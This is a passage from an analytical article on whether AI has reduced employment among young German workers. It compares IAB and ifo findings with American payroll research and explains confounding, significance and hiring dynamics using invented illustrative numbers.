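If AI reduces the work in an office, the employer may cut everyone's week from 40 hours to 37 and keep all the staff. A count of full-time workers would not change, so it would understate the harm from AI. But if a clerk goes down to 25 hours, the count drops by one even though more than half of the clerk's work remains. The same happens if the clerk chose shorter hours to look after a child. If such switches became more common in offices than elsewhere, the gap in employment growth would overstate the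 loss in exposed occupations.

Freelancers, including many translators, are a more serious omission. A company might replace several of them with one full-time employee who uses AI, which would add one job to the exposed group even though the freelancers had lost a client. Leaving freelancers out therefore understates AI's harm to employment, possibly by quite a lot in a few occupations. Since most full-time work in Germany is salaried, the effect on the national gap is probably small.

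Part-time jobs held by students are missing too, though they are some graduates' first step into a profession. If a firm used AI instead of a working student, the results would not show this until the firm also hired fewer full-time beginners.

The IAB counts only full-time workers, so growth in part-time jobs can't hide a loss of full-time ones, whereas a count of all employees would treat a ten-hour job and a forty-hour job as equal. However, the IAB's measure doesn't capture freelancers or changes in hours among full-time staff.

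### Why a positive gap does not mean that AI created jobs

All of these objections also apply to the opposite claim, that AI creates jobs. The gaps of almost 6 and about 5 points prove this only if both groups would have grown equally fast without AI and nobody moved between them.

The size of the gaps is a reason to doubt that AI caused them. The dilution estimate based on the IAB figures for AI use, 41% and 13%, can also be applied to gains. On the same assumptions, to produce a gap of 6 points, AI would have had to raise the number of full-time workers in their thirties by 6 / (0.41 − 0.13), or about 21%, in every establishment using it. For the older group the figure is about 18%. Effects that large are not credible, especially as even fewer establishments used AI earlier in the period.

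Studies that compare firms instead of occupations suggest a much smaller effect on employment. Aldasoro and colleagues (2026), also listed in the IAB bibliography, used data on more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. Because firms that were already growing may be more likely to adopt AI, they assigned each European firm the adoption rate of similar American firms to isolate the effect of AI. They found adoption raised labour productivity by 4%, through more capital per worker, and had no adverse effect on employment. They did not determine the longer-term effects.

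Their method doesn't require sorting occupations, and an employee who changes tasks within the same firm doesn't affect the result. Its own weakness is that it can miss job cuts at competitors, which may lose customers to a firm that uses AI. Still, if AI makes workers about 4% more productive, it is very unlikely to have expanded staff by a fifth.

Most of the positive gap among workers over 30 must therefore have other causes, such as the long-running trend towards skilled desk work or the slump in manufacturing. If these also favoured exposed occupations among the under-30s, AI could have reduced young workers' employment growth by more than 1.2 points.

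## Young workers: AI or the weak economy

Among workers aged 20 to 29, the employment gap was −1.2 points. The weak economy alone could have produced a gap of that size if jobs exposed to AI were more common in the industries that were doing badly.

### How a downturn can look like AI

In this example, which uses invented numbers, AI has no effect on employment. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of jobs falls by 5% in weak sectors and stays constant in other sectors, whether or not the jobs are exposed to AI. 70% of young workers in exposed occupations work in weak sectors, compared with 40% of those in less exposed occupations.

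| | Exposed | Less exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of workers in weak sectors | 70% | 40% |
| Change in weak sectors | −5% | −5% |
| Change in other sectors | 0% | 0% |
| Total change | −3.5% | −2.0% |

The employment gap is −1.5 points, slightly larger than the one the IAB found. Exposed and less exposed jobs did equally well within each kind of sector, but a reader who saw only the last row might blame AI for the gap. Statisticians call this confounding. The resulting gap equals the effect of the weak economy times the difference in shares, here −5 × (0.70 − 0.40) = −1.5.

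The weak economy can also hide harm from AI. If the two shares were reversed, with 40% of exposed workers and 70% of less exposed workers in weak sectors, the gap would be +1.5 points without any effect of AI. An observed gap of −1.2 points would then imply an AI effect of −2.7 points on the exposed group. This scenario is at least as plausible for Germany, because manufacturing has been weak and many production jobs rank low on exposure. The IAB's press release doesn't break young workers down by exposure and sector, so it is unclear in which direction the weak economy distorts the raw gap.

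### Two causes in one equation

A regression can separate the two causes by estimating both at once. The IAB did not print its equation in the press release, but the simplest version would be:

growth = a + b × exposure + c × weakness + error

Each observation is a group of jobs, such as clerks in mechanical engineering. In this version, exposure is 1 for exposed occupations, weakness is 1 for weak sectors, and both are otherwise 0. The number a is growth in less exposed jobs in healthy sectors. The difference in growth between exposed and less exposed jobs in the same economic situation is b, and the difference between weak and healthy sectors at the same level of exposure is c. The error covers everything else that happened to those jobs.

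The next table applies the equation to the invented example, first with no AI effect and then with a loss of one point in every exposed job.

| | AI has no effect | AI costs exposed jobs 1 point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposed, weak sector | −5% | −6% |
| Exposed, other sector | 0% | −1% |
| Less exposed, weak sector | −5% | −5% |
| Less exposed, other sector | 0% | 0% |
| Raw employment gap | −1.5 | −2.5 |
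| b (AI exposure) | 0 | −1 |
| c (weak economy) | −5 | −5 |

The raw gap is off by 1.5 points in both columns, but b is correct in both because the regression compares exposed with less exposed jobs separately within the weak and healthy sectors, then combines the two comparisons.

In real data, most occupations are spread over many sectors. Both carmakers and hospitals employ accountants, for example. A researcher might therefore give each occupation a weakness score, such as the share of its workers in shrinking sectors. The IAB's phrase "occupations in economically weakening sectors" suggests that it used a similar measure. Researchers can also estimate b separately for each year since 2022 to see whether a link is growing.

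The method removes only the economic weakness that the researchers measured. In its forecast for 2026, the IAB (2026) blamed the poor labour market since 2022 on both the weak economy and a "transformation crisis", a structural change in what German industry produces and how. A supplier of parts for petrol engines might stop hiring young engineers because it expects electric cars to take over, even in a year when its sales hold up. A measure based on current output would miss that decision. If such hiring cuts were concentrated in exposed occupations, b would include them and overstate the harm from AI.

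The estimates also become less precise when exposure and weakness are correlated. In the invented example the correlation is only about 0.3, which makes the uncertainty around b about 5% larger than it would be with no correlation. A correlation of 0.8 would make it 67% larger. If every exposed job were in a weak sector and every other job in a healthy one, no regression could separate the two causes.

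### The result for ages 20 to 29

For workers in their twenties, the IAB found that the link with AI exposure was small and statistically insignificant, though growing. The link with the weak economy was clear and larger, and it was also growing. Schlenker concluded from this comparison that AI had probably played a minor part.

The press release describes both links but gives no estimate for either. Its only figure on the weak economy is a 4.2% fall in young people's employment in occupations in weakening sectors between 2022 and 2025. Comparing this figure with the 1.2 points doesn't show how much the economy mattered relative to AI, because the 4.2% is the total fall in one set of occupations, while the 1.2 points are a difference between two sets. Part of the 4.2% fall would also have happened in a boom, because smaller birth cohorts were reaching working age.

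A fairer comparison would subtract the change in occupations outside the weakening sectors. The press release doesn't report that change, but it can be roughly estimated. The falls of 3.8% and 2.6% that *manage it* cited put the overall fall in young full-time employment between those two rates, say at 3.2%. If half of young workers were in the weakening sectors, employment among the other half fell by 2.2%, which is 2 points less than in the weakening sectors. The weak economy would still have a larger effect than AI, though by much less than the published figures suggest.

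The timing is hard to interpret because both links strengthened. The spread of AI could explain a growing link, but so could any economic weakness that the IAB failed to measure, since it would have built up over the same years.

Data for 2026 should be more informative, because output picked up in the first half of the year while AI use kept spreading. The link should keep growing if AI is behind it. If the link mostly reflects unmeasured economic weakness, it should level off, though perhaps with a delay, because the recovery was narrow and firms often wait before they hire.

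A month before the study came out, Schlenker discussed the risk to beginners in an interview with Lohner. According to its introduction, the interview also covers how older employees benefit. This doesn't conflict with the October result, because the interview concerned what AI can do to young workers, while the study estimated how much of that had happened by 2025.

In the IAB's data, occupations exposed to AI did worse among young workers and better among older ones. This pattern would result if AI replaced beginners' routine work but helped their experienced colleagues. However, a downturn also hits young workers harder than older ones, so the age pattern alone is weak evidence that AI is the cause.

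### Why downturns hit the young first

When orders fall, an employer's cheapest option is to leave vacancies unfilled. Dismissals cost more, and German law requires employers who cut jobs for business reasons to consider age and length of service when choosing whom to dismiss. Short-time work (*Kurzarbeit*), in which the state replaces part of the wages lost when a firm cuts hours, also protects people who already have a job, but it doesn't help those still looking for one. Young people are more often on fixed-term contracts, which a firm can let expire, and a firm may decide not to keep its apprentices once they qualify.

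An invented firm with 100 employees, 20 of them under 30, shows how strong this effect can be. In a normal year, four younger employees leave, two turn 30, and six older employees leave or retire. The firm replaces the ten who left with six recruits under 30 and four older ones, so both age groups stay the same size. Then business turns bad, and the firm hires half as many people in each age group.

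| | Under 30 | 30 and over | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employees at the start | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Leave the firm | −4 | −6 | −10 |
| Turn 30 | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Newly hired | +3 | +2 | +5 |
| Employees after one year | 17 | 78 | 95 |
| Change | −15% | −2.5% | −5% |

The firm has dismissed nobody and has cut hiring equally for young and old, yet the number of younger employees falls six times as fast in percentage terms. The table would look the same if the firm had halved its hiring because it bought AI software. To find the cause, researchers have to compare young people in exposed jobs with those in less exposed jobs and account for how business is going. The regression is meant to do this.

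A fall in full-time employment among young people does not necessarily mean that more of them are idle. Hellwagner and Weber (2026), in *Generation Z so häufig im Arbeitsmarkt wie junge Leute seit Jahrzehnten nicht*, found that young people's participation in the labour market had risen considerably since 2015 and had kept rising despite the economic crisis. Participation covers people who have a job, including a part-time one, or are looking for one. Young people, and students especially, work disproportionately often in restaurants and shops. Some of the decline in full-time employment may therefore reflect more young people working part-time while they study. The IAB's full-time figures leave out both these students and graduates who wanted an office job but took shifts in a café instead. Hellwagner and Weber's result rules out a general retreat of young people from the labour market,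 but it is little evidence of whether they get the jobs they trained for.

### What "not statistically significant" means

A result that is not statistically significant does not show that there is no effect, though it is easily misread that way. Suppose the regression estimates the link with AI exposure, after allowing for the weak economy, at −1.2 points with a standard error of 0.9. Both numbers are invented, since the IAB published neither in its press release. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically lies from the true value by chance.

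The usual 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, or more exactly 1.96:

−1.2 ± 1.96 × 0.9 = −1.2 ± 1.8, or from about −3.0 to +0.6

The interval includes zero, so the estimate is not statistically significant. If there were no link, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 18% of the time, and researchers normally require less than 5%. But the interval also includes −2.4, which is as far from the estimate as zero is, so the data fit a loss of 2.4 points as well as they fit no loss.

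The estimates are uncertain even though the IAB has records on almost every employee, because each occupation has its own ups and downs for reasons unrelated to AI or the economy, such as a change in the rules for tax advisers or a new training scheme for carers. With only a few hundred occupations, some of these changes will coincide with AI exposure by chance. Halving the standard error would take about four times as many occupations, which is more than Germany has.

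With a standard error of 0.9 points, a study like this one would find a significant result only about 27% of the time if the true loss were 1.2 points. The loss would have to be about 2.5 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. By the earlier dilution estimate, that corresponds to a loss of about 9% of young full-time workers in every establishment that uses AI. The study could easily miss a smaller loss, such as 3% or 4%.

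This affects how reassuring earlier German studies are. In February 2026, the federal government answered questions from the Green parliamentary group by saying there was so far no empirical evidence that AI systematically made it harder to start a career, according to heise online's *Federal Government*. It cited IAB studies that had found no significant declines among young employees. The statement was accurate, and the October result would not contradict it, because the link is still not significant. But if those earlier studies were about as precise as the invented one, they would have missed a moderate loss more often than not.

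The strengthening link is a reason for some extra concern, though less than it might seem, because the yearly estimates may not be independent. If each estimate measures the change since 2022, the 2025 figure includes everything that happened in 2023 and 2024, and a chance change in the first year carries over into the next two. A hypothetical series of −0.2 for 2023, −0.7 for 2024 and −1.2 for 2025 could therefore be the result of random drift. The IAB would have to test the trend itself to show that it was more than drift, and its press release doesn't mention such a test.

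The result is better evidence against a large effect than against a small one. A true loss of 6 points would be very unlikely to produce a "slightly negative" and insignificant link, unless the standard error was far larger than the invented one. A loss of one or two points remains quite possible.

### When struggling firms automate

The weak economy may itself lead companies to use AI. A company that loses orders has a strong reason to cut costs, and AI is one way to do so. If that AI use then reduced the number of jobs for beginners, the losses could not be attributed to AI or the economy alone, because the jobs would have survived if either had been absent.

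Suppose that in the invented example only struggling firms use AI to save on staff, so AI reduces exposed jobs by 2 percentage points in weak sectors and has no effect in healthy ones. In weak sectors, exposed jobs then fall by 7% and less exposed jobs by 5%, while jobs in healthy sectors stay constant. If the exposed and less exposed groups are equally large and their shares in weak sectors are the same as before, the regression gives b = −1.1 for AI and c = −5.9 for the weak economy. It therefore understates the average loss from AI among exposed jobs, which is actually 1.4 points, and overstates the effect of the weak economy by 0.9 points.

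Researchers can partly fix this by adding a third term, exposure × weakness, which lets AI's effect differ in weak sectors. The regression would then correctly attribute the 2 points to exposed jobs in weak sectors. But a precise estimate would require even more data, and the IAB's two-cause estimate is already too imprecise to be statistically significant. The press release does not mention such a term.

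The evidence on which firms use AI mostly weighs against this objection. The IWH names larger, younger and more productive firms as the main adopters of new technology, and these are not the firms most likely to be in trouble. A firm short of cash may well postpone a software project, but many establishments use generative AI without spending anything on it, so lack of money is less of an obstacle than it was with robots. The surveys also show which firms use AI, whereas the objection is about what they use it for. A growing firm might use it to serve more customers, while a shrinking one might use it to avoid replacing a clerk who leaves.

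AI can also weaken a sector. If companies write their own advertising copy with a chatbot, advertising agencies lose orders, and a regression might count those losses as economic weakness, so it matters how the IAB identified weakening sectors. A measure from the years before ChatGPT, such as a sector's energy use or exports, would avoid this problem because AI could not have influenced it. But it would miss any weakness that began later for other reasons.

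*Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) examines changes in the age mix within individual Swedish employers. This removes much of the influence of weak demand, because a slump in orders affects the whole employer. Comparing age groups is not enough by itself, since a hiring freeze also changes the age mix, as the invented firm with 100 employees shows. The evidence for an AI effect is much more convincing if employment of young people falls in exposed jobs relative to less exposed jobs at the same employer. German social insurance records identify both workplace and occupation, so the IAB could make that comparison for Germany, at least for employers large enough to have both kinds of job.

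Another check is to compare the recent decline with past downturns. The Dallas Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, compared young Americans' recent chances of entering exposed occupations with those in earlier business cycles, and concluded that the recent decline was not typically cyclical. A German version could use the 2009 recession, which came before AI chatbots. If young people in what are now exposed occupations also fell behind then, the recent pattern would look like an ordinary downturn. The comparison would be imperfect because the 2009 recession was short and sharp, while the recent weakness has been mild and has lasted for years.

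I expect that the two causes overlapped fairly little from 2022 to 2025, because few struggling firms had probably used AI intensively by then.

 It will matter more in later years, as more firms of every kind use the technology.

### Manufacturing and occupations without a degree

The link between AI exposure and employment is slightly negative on average across all young workers. The IAB sees a possible warning signal in manufacturing and non-graduate occupations, where the trend in young people's employment was negative at higher levels of AI exposure.

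The dpa report in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung combined workers in industry with those in non-academic occupations, describing dangers "in industry, above all in non-academic occupations". The two groups overlap only partly. A young engineer at a car supplier belongs only to the first, a bank clerk with an apprenticeship only to the second, and a purchasing clerk at a machine builder to both.

AI can matter more in non-graduate occupations even though they are less exposed to it on average. The IAB compares occupations within this group. Bookkeepers and office clerks, who in Germany often train through an apprenticeship, do much of their work on a screen, while cooks and roofers don't. The warning signal means that young people did worse in occupations like bookkeeping and office work than in occupations like cooking and roofing.

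Dinelli contrasted this result with the public debate, which is mostly about graduates. In March, for example, the author and speaker Hans Rusinek told Handelsblatt (2026) that the recession was the main reason for beginners' difficulties. He also saw early signs of a German "graduation gap", in which graduates are more often unemployed than the population as a whole, and thought AI was largely responsible for it. The American debate is similar. Iscenko and Millet (2026) describe a widespread fear that AI will eliminate entry-level office jobs first, and cite surveys in which most recent graduates believe AI is reducing the number of such jobs in their field.

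An ifo survey of German firms, cited in a Bundestag paper, gives some support to the concern about graduates. In the survey, 14% of firms already used AI for tasks that beginners typically do, and another 40% expected AI to take over such tasks within three years. Among firms using AI, almost 20% thought it would be easy or very easy to partly replace graduates with less qualified staff who work with AI. If firms did this on a large scale, graduates would lose jobs to non-graduates, which is nearly the opposite of the IAB's warning signal. But firms that consider this replacement easy may not carry it out.

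There are several possible explanations for the IAB's result:

- AI may be replacing routine office work, such as entering orders and checking invoices, that firms used to give to young clerks. This fits the exposure scores, but in manufacturing it has to reckon with the low share of establishments using generative AI.
- Manufacturers may be cutting office staff because business is bad. Almost all of manufacturing has been under pressure, so a measure of sector weakness has little variation left to work with there, and AI exposure may simply mark the office jobs that firms cut first.
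- Ordinary software may be responsible. Firms were automating bookkeeping and order processing long before ChatGPT.
- Young people may be choosing a degree over a commercial apprenticeship, in which case employers would have fewer young clerks even if they wanted more.

The second explanation seems strongest for manufacturing, given the timing of the slump. For non-graduate occupations in general, the first and third are hard to tell apart without knowing whether the decline sped up after 2022.

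The warning signals could also be due to chance, which becomes more likely as researchers examine more groups. If AI had no effect anywhere and they tested ten independent groups at the usual 5% threshold, the probability of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With twenty groups it would be 64%. The press release names two groups with a warning signal, but not how many the IAB examined or whether the links in these two were significant. Because the two groups overlap, they are also weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

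Even if the link were significant in one group and insignificant in another, that would not prove that the groups differ. Suppose the estimate is −1.6 for non-graduate occupations (standard error 0.7) and −0.4 for graduate occupations (standard error 1.2). Only the first is significant, but the difference between them is −1.2, with a standard error of √(0.7² + 1.2²), or about 1.4, so it could easily be due to chance.

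The comparison could also miss harm to graduates, because most graduate occupations are highly exposed and there are few less exposed ones to compare them with. If AI reduced the hiring of young lawyers, economists and engineers by similar amounts, a regression within graduate occupations would show almost no link with exposure. Dinelli's point is a good reason to pay more attention to young clerks and technicians, whom the debate has largely ignored, but it does not rule out harm to graduates.

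The IAB can test the warning signal by checking whether the 2026 figures show the same links in manufacturing and non-graduate occupations. If it checks only these two groups, which it has already named, a chance finding would probably not appear again.

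## Workers in post and new hires: the ifo indicator

The IAB counted people who held full-time jobs in 2022 and again in 2025. Economists call the number of people in jobs at a given date a stock. Hires are the people employers take on during a period. If AI mainly leads firms to recruit fewer beginners, hires should fall well before the stock does, and a study of the stock could miss the change for some time.

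On 9 November 2026, four weeks after the IAB study, the ifo Institut in Munich published an early indicator that covers both workers in post and new hires. Its headline figure for young people looks far worse than the IAB's.

### How hiring can fall while employment barely changes

Simple bookkeeping connects the two quantities:

stock at the end = stock at the start + hires − people who leave

The next table applies this to an invented occupation with 100,000 workers, in which employers cut hiring by a quarter.

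| | Normal year | Less hiring, same number leave | Less hiring, fewer leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workers at the start | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Leave | −12,000 | −12,000 | −10,000 |
| Hired | +12,000 | +9,000 | +9,000 |
| Workers at the end | 100,000 | 97,000 | 99,000 |
| Change in hires | 0% | −25% | −25% |
| Change in stock | 0% | −3% | −1% |

The last column is the most realistic for a weak economy, because people are reluctant to leave a job when new ones are scarce. Someone looking for a first job finds a quarter fewer openings, while employment falls by 1%.

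Hires are also an imperfect measure because they include people who only switch employers. A bookkeeper who moves from one insurer to another counts as a hire, although the move adds nobody to the occupation. In a downturn fewer people switch employers, so total hires fall even if just as many beginners find work. Splitting hires by age, as ifo does, reduces this problem because few of the youngest hires are changing jobs in mid-career.

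A stock also reacts faster if it covers only a few birth years. Suppose that everyone starts work at 20, and that after 2022 employers take on 20% fewer people from each birth year that reaches that age. Three years later, three birth years are smaller:

| Age group | Birth years in the group | Fall in the stock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20–24 | 5 | 12% |
| 20–29 | 10 | 6% |
| 20–64 | 45 | 1.3% |

The same cut in hiring therefore looks twice as large among people aged 20 to 24 as among all people in their twenties, and it is barely visible in the workforce as a whole. In reality, people start work at different ages, so the differences are less clear-cut, but the effect is still largest among people aged 20 to 24.

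### What ifo found

The ifo Institut compares employment and hires by age in 140 occupations and relates them to AI exposure. The accompanying working paper, *AI and the Labor Market* (2026), asks in its subtitle whether AI is a productivity driver or a job killer. Clemens Fuest, the institute's president, wrote it with several colleagues. The main figures are in a report by the news agency dpa, Knauth's *Ersetzbar am Arbeitsplatz* (2026) ("Replaceable at work"):

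| Group | Change since 2022 |
| --- | --- |
| Full-time workers aged 20–24, most exposed occupations | −14% (from about 279,000 to 239,000) |
| Workers of all ages, exposed occupations | +1.8% |
| Workers of all ages, non-exposed occupations | −6.4% |

Data entry and word processing top the list of exposed occupations, followed by software developers, bookkeepers, database and network technicians, and authors and journalists. Senior managers are exposed too, since AI could do a considerable part of a managing director's work much faster. The non-exposed occupations are mainly crafts and other manual work.

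Fuest said there was no sign so far of broad job losses, but that people starting out in working life were the first to feel the change. His co-author Oliver Falck regards the decline among beginners as an early warning. The size of the decline is consistent with both statements. The most exposed occupations have 40,000 fewer young full-time workers than in 2022. That is less than 0.1% of the roughly 46 million people in work in Germany, so the loss can be serious for one age group without being noticeable in the national total.

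ifo's economists stress that AI can affect jobs in opposite ways. It can automate tasks, so that an employer needs fewer people, or it can make the people who do them more productive, which economists call augmentation. A fall among beginners alongside growth in exposed occupations as a whole would fit a mixture of the two, but as with the IAB's results by age, so would an ordinary hiring freeze.

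For all ages, the employment gap is 1.8 − (−6.4) = 8.2 points in favour of exposed occupations. This is larger than either of the IAB's gaps for workers over 30, probably because ifo drew its groups differently. If there were only two groups and total employment had stayed constant, exposed occupations would have to account for 78% of all workers, since 0.78 × 1.8 ≈ 0.22 × 6.4. Either ifo counts most of the labour market as exposed, or it has a middle group that neither percentage covers. Either way, its non-exposed group is probably narrower than the IAB's less exposed one, with a larger share of manual jobs.

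Generative AI can't lay tiles or weld, so it is unlikely to have directly caused much of the 6.4% fall. The slump in manufacturing and the retirement of older manual workers are better explanations. Both make occupations exposed to AI look better by comparison, as they probably did in the IAB's results for workers over 30. The same may be true for beginners, depending on which young people the downturn affected most.

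### The two studies compared

| | IAB, October 2026 | ifo Institut, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Youngest group | 20–29 | 20–24 |
| Stock or hires | Stock of full-time workers | Both; the 14% refers to the stock of full-time workers |
| Exposure | High against lower exposure, measure not named in the press release | 140 occupations, ranked by how far AI could replace human work |
| Weak economy | Estimated alongside AI | Not removed from the 14% |
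| Period | 2022 to 2025 | "Since 2022" |
| Result for the youngest | Gap of −1.2 points | Fall of 14% in the most exposed occupations |
| Result overall | Exposed occupations did better | Exposed occupations did better |

The two institutes' findings are more alike than their headlines. Both find that exposed occupations have done better than the rest since 2022 and that problems are mainly among the young, and neither sees a general loss of jobs to AI. They differ on how large the problems among the young are and how confidently to link them to AI. The IAB thinks AI has probably played a minor part, whereas ifo's press release has "strong effect" in its title.

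Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing 14% with 1.2 points, although the 14% is the total fall in one group of occupations, not an employment gap. The IAB figure closest to ifo's is the 3.8% fall in full-time employment among people in their twenties in exposed occupations, which *manage it* reported.

A fall of 3.8% is still far smaller than one of 14%, but both figures could be right even if the institutes had used the same list of occupations. Suppose people aged 20 to 24 made up 30% of the IAB's young workers in exposed occupations, and their number fell by 14%. For the whole group to shrink by 3.8%, the number aged 25 to 29 would have to rise by (0.30 × 14 − 3.8) / 0.70, or about 0.6%. The entire loss would then be among people aged 20 to 24, but the percentage fall would be much smaller in a study of everyone under 30.

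German students usually graduate in their mid-twenties, or later if they take a master's degree, so full-time workers aged 20 to 24 are mostly people who trained through an apprenticeship, such as office clerks and IT specialists. ifo's figure for this age group is therefore weak evidence about university graduates, despite the debate it fed into. It fits well with the possible warning signal that the IAB found in non-graduate occupations, using a wider age group. This match is only suggestive, because the weak economy could explain both results.

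#### Smaller birth years

Some of the 14% reflects smaller birth years rather than employers' decisions. Germany recorded about 3.78 million births from 1998 to 2002, when most people aged 20 to 24 in 2022 were born. It recorded about 3.55 million, or 6% fewer, from 2001 to 2005, the corresponding years for that age group in 2025. The same calculation for people aged 20 to 29 gives a fall of 3%. Immigration has offset part of the decline, but smaller birth years alone could account for a good share of ifo's figure and most of the IAB's 3.8%.

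After subtracting the 6%, about eight points of ifo's fall remain. AI, the weak economy or young people studying for longer could have caused them. How much to attribute to AI depends mainly on how the number of people of the same age in non-exposed occupations changed, because smaller birth cohorts and a general hiring freeze would affect them too. If their number fell by 12%, the employment gap for this age group would be only −2 points, close to the IAB's result. If it fell by 4%, the gap would be −10 points, and AI would be a much more likely cause.

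The larger gap seems less likely. Non-exposed occupations lost 6.4% of their workers across all ages, and employers who cut back usually do so by hiring less, which affects young people most. The number of young workers in these occupations therefore probably fell by more than 4%. This is uncertain, partly because retirements also contribute to the 6.4%, and an employer who is losing older roofers may be keen to recruit young ones.

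#### Which occupations, and until when

ifo's 14% covers only the most exposed occupations. If the IAB's exposed group is wider, it includes more jobs in which AI can do little so far, and any effect of AI would be weaker there on average. The narrower group is better for detecting harm. But it also gives a lot of weight to software development, and many technology firms recruited heavily during the pandemic and then stopped. Measured from the high point of 2022, a return to normal hiring would look like a loss.

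The end date of the data may also matter. The IAB's data stop in 2025. If ifo's data run into 2026, they cover more months of spreading AI use, but also a spring when far fewer people were in work than a year earlier. A later end date would make a real AI effect larger, but it would also increase the effect of anything else that was getting worse.

The age limits and the smaller birth years are the most important differences, because together they could turn a modest problem into a 14% fall. ifo's narrow age group makes its indicator better at showing early that beginners are struggling. The IAB's study is the better guide to the cause, because it estimates the links with AI and the weak economy together. A similar estimate for people aged 20 to 24, covering new hires as well as workers in post, would do much to settle the matter.

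### Employers' hiring decisions

In ifo Institut's *Jeder dritte Personalverantwortliche stellt aktuell keine Berufseinsteigenden mehr ein* (2026), published on 1 December, ifo and the job platform Stepstone analysed answers from German human resources managers. Of those managers, 29% said they were currently hiring no career starters, which the title rounds up to one in three. The most common reason, given by 38% of those hiring none, was that they had no need for staff. Cost pressure was another frequent reason, while only 4% named AI and automation. Christina Langer, an economist at ifo and Stepstone, concluded that AI alone could not explain the difficulties of starting a career.

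About 1.2% of all the managers (4% of the 29% hiring no beginners) cited AI as the reason, compared with 11% who said they needed nobody. These figures appear to strongly support the IAB's view that business conditions matter more, but the 4% is probably too low. If a team of five gets through its work with the help of a chatbot, its manager may sincerely answer that there is no need for a sixth person. The 29% also excludes firms that used to take ten beginners and now take six, since they are still hiring. The survey makes it unlikely that many employers have deliberately replaced beginners with AI, but it doesn't rule out that AI has reduced the number they need.

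The Kiel Institute's *AI is transforming job profiles* (2026) reports that firms using AI intensively hired skilled workers more often, while simple office tasks declined and total employment remained stable. Total employment can therefore hold steady even when there are fewer openings for people whose first job would have been simple office work. Language modelling and speech recognition were associated with higher employment, and AI for image recognition and translation with lower employment, especially in clerical and administrative jobs. These are associations, and firms that adopt a lot of AI may have been moving towards skilled staff anyway.

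### What the government could say in February

The IAB studies behind the federal government's February answer to the Green parliamentary group had found no significant declines among young employees. That finding concerns people who already have jobs, so recruitment could still have fallen sharply, as in the example of the invented occupation.

The government's answer and a further parliamentary question on 30 July (Drucksache 21/7421) both came before the IAB's October study and the ifo indicator. The government would now find it harder to repeat that there is no evidence of AI "systematically" hindering beginners. There is evidence that beginners in exposed occupations are doing badly, but it is still unclear how much of this AI has caused, and "systematically" is open to interpretation.

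### What firms expect

The evidence so far covers what has happened or what employers say they are doing now. ifo also asks firms how they expect their staffing to change, and newspapers often print these forecasts next to employment figures as if they were the same kind of evidence. The forecasts have some value because the firms will make the staffing decisions, but they are still guesses about a technology that most managers have used for only a short time.

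The ifo Institute's *A Quarter of Companies in Germany Expect Job Cuts Due to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports what firms expected over the next five years. Of these firms, 27.1% expected AI to lead to job cuts, 5.2% expected additional jobs, and two thirds expected no change. In industry, more than a third expected cuts. Firms that expected cuts estimated them at about 8% on average. If all firms were the same size, this would amount to 0.271 × 8, or 2.2% of jobs over five years, before counting any new ones. That is under half a percent a year, which would be hard to detect in national statistics even if every firm were right.

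Fuest said in June 2025 that the productivity gains would take a few years to have measurable effects on the labour market. ifo published its early indicator seventeen months later. He may have meant employment as a whole, where ifo still sees no broad losses.

By June 2026 around half of German firms considered job cuts because of AI possible, according to a trade site's account of a newer ifo survey, *AI is transforming workforce planning* (2026). It listed standardised processes, data processing and administrative work as the most vulnerable areas. The share is about twice that of firms expecting cuts a year earlier, but the two figures don't form a trend because a firm can consider cuts possible without expecting any.

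In August, news outlets reported ifo's results on pay. Many firms expected AI to lower wages, according to the Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *KI drückt auf Löhne und macht Berufseinstieg schwieriger* (2026). The OECD's *German Companies Anticipate AI-Driven Wage Declines* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, adds that firms expected this especially for workers with less than five years of experience. More firms expected harm than benefit. The summary gives "over 3,000" as the number of firms predicting lower wages, but this is probably the number that took part in the survey.

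If starting pay fell, firms would have less reason to replace beginners, and some of the harm from AI would appear in starting salaries rather than in the number of jobs. Neither the IAB's employment gap nor ifo's 14% would measure that. In Germany, however, collective agreements set starting pay in many firms, and an employer bound by one can't simply offer a new clerk less. Such a firm is more likely to hire fewer beginners instead.

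## The same question in other countries

The best-known evidence that AI harms beginners comes from the United States. In August 2025 three economists at Stanford University reported that employment of the youngest workers had fallen in occupations exposed to AI since ChatGPT appeared. Researchers in several European countries have since repeated the analysis with their own data, and some found a clear loss while others found none.

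### The American payroll study

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, a company that runs the payroll for about one in six American workers. They sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure and track monthly employment by age. They have revised the paper several times, and the August 2026 version has data up to June 2026.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of that version, reports that employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations after November 2022 and grew by about 10% in the other three. It puts employment in the exposed occupations 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Calculated the IAB's way, the employment gap is −21 points, against −1.2 in Germany.

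The shortfall was 15% when the data ended in July 2025, so it has kept growing. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the paper reports no widespread loss of jobs.

Almost half of the 21-point gap comes from growth in less exposed occupations. If young Americans found more work in hospitals for reasons unrelated to AI, the gap would widen without further harm to entry-level office workers.

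The American data also show that the change came about because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them lost or left their jobs. Employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where AI complements their work. Among young workers, it fell in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while among experienced workers it rose in jobs that depend on practice. Base pay has hardly changed so far.

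### Comparing workers within the same firm

Weak firms can distort the comparison in the same way as weak sectors. Here is an invented example with two employers:

| Young workers | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software company, exposed | 900 | 720 | −20% |
| Software company, less exposed | 100 | 80 | −20% |
| Hospital, exposed | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| Hospital, less exposed | 900 | 900 | 0% |
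| Both employers, exposed | 1,000 | 820 | −18% |
| Both employers, less exposed | 1,000 | 980 | −2% |

The overall employment gap is −16 points because the software company had a bad year. Neither employer treated its exposed workers worse than its other workers.

To remove such shocks, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimate an equation that looks roughly like this:

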